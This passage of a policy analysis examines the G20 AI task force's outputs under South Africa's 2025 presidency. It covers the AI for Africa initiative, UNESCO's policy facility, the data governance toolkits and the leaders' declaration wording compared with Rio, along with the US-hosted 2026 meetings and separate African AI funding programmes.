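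The American texts went further on employment than the task force's. One of the statement's six pillars covers the workforce. In a separate set of AI Prosperity Objectives, the G20 (2026) ministers backed apprenticeships, employer-paid training and courses that may come with a promise of a job. The measures are voluntary and deal almost entirely with skills.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents the outcome as a consensus, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed (IANS, 2026). The texts themselves are more cautiously attributed to ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". The United States claimed this consensus without inviting South Africa, a full member, although in 2025 it had objected to a declaration adopted at a meeting it had chosen not to attend.

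If Lutnick was right, most of the governments behind the Johannesburg declaration accepted a very different text on AI less than ten months later. They may have seen no contradiction, since both documents are general and non-binding. But it would mean that the host's preferences explain much of what the G20 says about AI each year.

Finance ministers and central bank governors discussed AI separately, in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. The U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) describes AI as a general-purpose technology and predicts that economies that embrace its responsible use will "likely set the pace of global growth". It also covers risks to the financial sector, cyber resilience and fraudsters' use of AI, and mentions a forthcoming paper on responsible adoption from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.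 All members present agreed to the statement except China, which objected to four paragraphs on the world economy, trade imbalances and debt, none of which mentions AI.

The two sets of ministers discussed AI in the same state and the same week but produced separate texts, so the divide that the task force was meant to bridge remained. None of the six guest countries at Asheville was African.

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported in October that the US invitation list left out South Africa and added Poland. On 7 December, Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026) confirmed that Ramaphosa and other officials could not attend. It traces the ban to a wider dispute in which Washington has accused South Africa of supporting Hamas and moving close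 to Iran, and has baselessly claimed that white farmers there face genocide.

The heads of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank will be absent too, because the United States has invited only the leaders of sovereign states, according to 凤凰网's *所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成“闭门会”？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site. The commentary does not mention the African Union, which is a full member of the G20 but not a state. South Africa did not contest its exclusion by trying to attend. Ramaphosa's spokesman told eNCA, a South African broadcaster, that the country would stay away during the United States' presidency and return when Britain takes over.

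## What the task force produced and what the leaders adopted

South Africa set the task force four deliverables, and each had produced some result by the end of its presidency. South Africa helped launch two practical projects, AI for Africa and the Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF). Officials held a workshop on data governance, and ministers discussed a statement that South Africa then issued alone. In November the leaders devoted four of the 122 paragraphs in their Johannesburg declaration to AI. No G20 text set a budget for any of this or required members to take part.

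### The AI for Africa Initiative

The AU developed AI for Africa with the South African presidency, as a "voluntary platform" for cooperation between the G20 and the AU. It is meant to give African countries better access to computing power, training, representative datasets and infrastructure. Neither the September chair's statement nor the leaders' declaration describes a secretariat, a way to join or a fund.

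There was probably a fuller plan than the one in the two G20 texts. At the launch conference, the South Centre (2025) praised the initiative's emphasis on making legal, ethical and technical rules consistent, which appears in neither text. It also offered legal advice on an "AI for Africa Fund", which it described only as being explored.

The South African government hosted the conference in Cape Town on 30 September and 1 October, with support from UNESCO. According to the German development ministry's account, *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (BMZ, 2025), raising technical and financial resources was central to the discussions. The ministry put Africa's share of the global AI market at 2.5% and its share of projected worldwide investment at 0.3%. Germany expressed "strong interest" in the commitments of G20 members, but the account does not list those commitments or mention a German pledge.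 Haddadi closed the AU's keynote by appealing for "the expected support", without naming a sum or donor.

On 1 October Britain announced two projects in response to AI for Africa, according to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. It put £1 million into a £2.75 million alliance with Canada's International Development Research Centre and Community Jameel, a philanthropic funder. The alliance will pay for experiments to find out which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. Britain also announced an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town, the twelfth laboratory in a programme it runs with Canada.

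Both projects fit the initiative's aims, and the hub will study safety risks that the task force's statement covered only briefly. But neither was designed to supply computing power, the first item on the initiative's list. Britain announced the projects within a day of the launch, so it must have planned them earlier, and AI for Africa was probably more an occasion to announce them than the reason for them.

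### UNESCO's policy assistance facility

TPAF is meant to help governments write AI policy by showing them what other countries have tried. *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund*, a report from the African business news site WeeTracker, describes it as a web-based resource combined with an assistance service. Governments can choose whether to use it. The September statement offered it to G20 members "and beyond", for AI policies that respect human rights and serve the public interest. The leaders' description refers only to "global experiences and research".

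UNESCO announced larger plans at the Cape Town conference to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff. Its announcement in Capital Ethiopia's *AI in Africa* (2025) gives no deadline or budget. UNESCO also said in the announcement that it had worked with 77 countries on AI ethics since 2021, 29 of them in Africa. That work began years before TPAF and is not one of its results, but it suggests that UNESCO has the contacts and experience to run such a facility.

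### Workshops, papers and toolkits

The data governance workshop is the best documented of those South Africa planned for the task force. Participants discussed how public-private partnerships might pay for shared pools of data, with priority for local languages. The AU, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and Research ICT Africa wrote an accompanying paper, *Data Governance Priorities for Equitable and Sustainable AI*, to help countries work out their own approach. The G20 statement "noted" the workshop and the paper, and acknowledged that priorities may differ between countries.

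The September statement has less about the other workshops. It does not mention the planned demonstration of ethical uses of AI or the report on best practices that was due to follow it. It has a section on AI in scientific research but does not mention a workshop on the subject. Officials may have held these events without recording them in the statement.

The data governance toolkit that the task force's statement credits to UNESCO is probably a local version of one that would have existed without the task force. UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the ITU and the AU Commission launched the original in Geneva on 8 July 2025, through a working group of the Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body on internet access. CADE's *New data governance toolkit launched to support inclusive and ethical digital transformation* (2025) describes it as a set of practical frameworks, legal tools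 and self-assessment exercises, covering questions such as cross-border data flows and privacy. The partners planned a local version for South Africa's presidency and pilot projects from late 2025. Using this existing work gave South Africa a more thoroughly prepared toolkit than it could have commissioned in a few months.

A second UNESCO toolkit, on reducing inequalities connected to the use of AI, is part of the Digital Economy Working Group's work. UNESCO prepared it for the presidency to guide policymakers from the design of an AI system to its deployment, and the working group held an online workshop on the subject on 4 and 5 June. The working group's G20 statement "noted" the toolkit as a practical resource. Countries can use either toolkit without anyone's permission, so both depend less on G20 politics than the rest of the task force's work does.

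### What the leaders adopted

The fourth deliverable was to be a high-level statement committing the whole G20 to ethical, accessible and resource-efficient AI. The September meeting produced only a chair's statement, and the closest substitute for the planned commitment was the AI section of the Johannesburg declaration (paragraphs 44 to 47).

In paragraph 44, the G20 (2025) leaders describe AI's potential to reduce inequalities, welcome the task force's work and commend South Africa's leadership. In paragraph 45, they reaffirm the 2019 AI Principles, promise to promote international cooperation and recognise the UN's role in it. They also list what governments must address to make AI trustworthy, including human rights, human oversight, bias and privacy. Paragraph 46 covers TPAF, and paragraph 47 covers AI for Africa.

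The section's title includes data governance, but the paragraphs mention it only in the task force's name and as the last item in that list, which the leaders copied word for word from the declaration of the 2024 G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The final text omits both the September wording on consent, fair pay and local ownership and the phrase "data free flow with trust", which the leaders had reaffirmed in Rio, so neither side of the earlier argument about data got its language in. The AI section also leaves out resource efficiency.

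Much of paragraph 47 comes from the task force's statement. One long sentence on voluntary contributions and "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" is identical in both, but the leaders changed the verbs elsewhere.

| Subject | Task force statement, September | Leaders' Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| TPAF | "welcomed" its establishment | "note" its establishment |
| AI for Africa | "acknowledged" the initiative | "welcome" its launch |
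| Computing power in Africa | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
| Voluntary contributions | "We encourage" | "We encourage" |

Diplomats choose these words carefully. The UN General Assembly has formally decided that "notes" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The G20 has no such rule, but its negotiators use the same vocabulary. To "acknowledge" something is to accept that it exists, and is usually only slightly warmer than to "note" it. To "welcome" something is to approve of it. None of these verbs requires a government to fund or join anything. "Encourage" urges action without specifying who should act. "We will" is a promise about the speakers' own conduct, so observers can later check whether they kept it.

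The leaders therefore approved of AI for Africa more clearly than the September statement had, but they were more neutral about TPAF and replaced the promise on computing power with general encouragement. The loss is smaller than it looks, because only South Africa had made the September promise, whereas most G20 members accepted the weaker November wording.

The declaration's AI section has no target, deadline or review, though the leaders accepted firmer terms on other subjects in the same document. They committed to carrying out the recommendations of South Africa's food security task force and to reviewing progress. They also adopted a 2030 target on young people who are not in work, education or training, and asked two international organisations to help monitor it.

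### Comparison with Rio

The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank that describes itself as activist, published a detailed assessment of the declaration in May 2026. It had sat in on the negotiations as an official resource partner to South Africa's sherpa team. In *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*, Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026) found that the AI section continued the work of the New Delhi and Rio summits. They approved of the role given to the UN, because China, the United States and the European Union dominate AI governance. But they called the text "institutionally cautious and operationally weak", and criticised it for leaving out Rio's language on the digital divide and on workers.

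The criticism about workers applies to the whole declaration. In Rio, the leaders had acknowledged that AI poses risks to workers' rights and well-being. They had encouraged companies to consult employees before bringing in new technology, and welcomed a decision by labour ministers to write guidelines on AI at work. The Johannesburg paragraphs on employment cover wages, social protection and labour rights without mentioning AI. Outside the section on AI, the declaration mentions it only in a paragraph on finance.

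The criticism about the digital divide needs qualifying, because the leaders did address the divide, though not in the AI section. In paragraph 108, well after that section, they reaffirm their commitment to bridge digital divides and to halve the digital gap between men and women by 2030. Paragraph 110 covers the divide in schools. But the Johannesburg text no longer links the divide to AI. The Rio text had acknowledged "growing digital divides within and between countries" in its AI section and called for help to developing countries in response. The Johannesburg commitment concerns internet connections, and a country could meet it and still lack the computing power to train a model.

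Ramburuth and colleagues also thought that the phrase "alongside other relevant existing fora" weakened the UN's role, but the Rio text already had the same phrase without "relevant". A change earlier in the paragraph matters more: in Rio, the leaders promised to promote "further discussions on international governance for AI", while in Johannesburg they promised "further discussions" without mentioning international governance. They also dropped Rio's passages on AI's effects on copyright and online misinformation, and their endorsement of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The last omission is odd because the Johannesburg text mentions a UNESCO facility for AI policy.

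Africa gained the most from the changes. Rio's AI section had nothing specific on African needs, while Johannesburg's has a full paragraph.

The institute's word counts give a rough measure of the language in the whole declaration. "Voluntary" appears 27 times, compared with 8 in Rio's, and "non-binding" appears 5 times, compared with once. Forms of "commit" fell only from 60 to 55, although the Rio text was shorter. "Voluntary" appeared 30 times in New Delhi's 2023 declaration, so Rio may have been the exception, and the institute saw only "a slight softening". The AI section fits the pattern, with two uses of "voluntary" where Rio's had none, and its only use of "commitments" refers to promises from earlier summits.

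### What a voluntary platform can do

Voluntary wording can still lead to action. Even the G20's successful projects depend on members choosing to contribute. The Johannesburg declaration reports that members and others had voluntarily channelled more than $100 billion to countries in need, using reserve assets issued by the International Monetary Fund or equivalent contributions. Willing governments can also commit money to a voluntary initiative, as Britain did in Cape Town, without waiting for governments that object.

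Unlike AI for Africa, however, the $100 billion effort gave governments a figure to reach and had existing trusts that could receive the money. Brazil's voluntary alliance against hunger also had a stronger start, because the Rio leaders explicitly invited countries, development banks and charities to join it. The G20 finance ministers launched their own Africa framework, which runs to 2030, and South Africa offered to support it with dedicated resources and annual updates. The AI paragraphs contain no sum, recipient or coordinator, and no request for the next presidency to continue the work. These gaps were a bigger weakness than the word "voluntary", and South Africa could have tried to fill some of them without asking any member to accept an obligation.

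### The record to December 2026

A year after the summit, no readily available public record showed which governments or companies had joined AI for Africa, how much money it had raised or whether it had provided any computing power. There was also no published list of the countries TPAF had helped. The AU and UNESCO may have done work they did not publicise, since advice to ministries often stays private. But organisations that want contributions usually announce the ones they receive, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that progress was slow.

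The initiative's money is separate from several larger sums for technology in Africa that are easily confused with it. The United Arab Emirates attended the Johannesburg summit as a guest and announced a $1 billion programme for AI in Africa there. A $100 million start-up fund came from the B20, the G20's business forum, and WeeTracker mentioned it in the same headline as the summit's "new AI push".

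The AI 10 Billion Initiative is the easiest to confuse with AI for Africa, because the African Development Bank (AfDB) and UNDP, which lead it, had both been knowledge partners to the task force. They launched it in Nairobi in February 2026. The bank's announcement, carried in eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026), traces the plan to the bank's own research and does not mention the G20. The partners hope to raise up to $10 billion and create up to 40 million jobs by 2035. Most of the work was still ahead in October, when a UNDP delegation visited the bank in Abidjan to move the plan "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

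A month later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a different $10 billion fund for AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

| Programme | Who is behind it | Sum | Connection to the task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Africa | AU and South African presidency | No published total | One of its deliverables |
| AI evidence alliance | Britain, a Canadian agency and a philanthropy | £2.75 million | Britain presented it as a response to AI for Africa |
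| UAE programme | United Arab Emirates | $1 billion pledged | Separate, announced at the summit |
| Start-up fund | B20 | $100 million | Separate |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | AfDB, UNDP and private partners | Up to $10 billion sought by 2035 | Separate, with two of the same partners |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | Adesina | $10 billion proposed | Separate |

Other organisations have meanwhile taken up the problem that AI for Africa was meant to address. UNDP and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, signed a partnership whose stated priority was access to computing power (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). The need remained in November 2026, when the AfDB warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).
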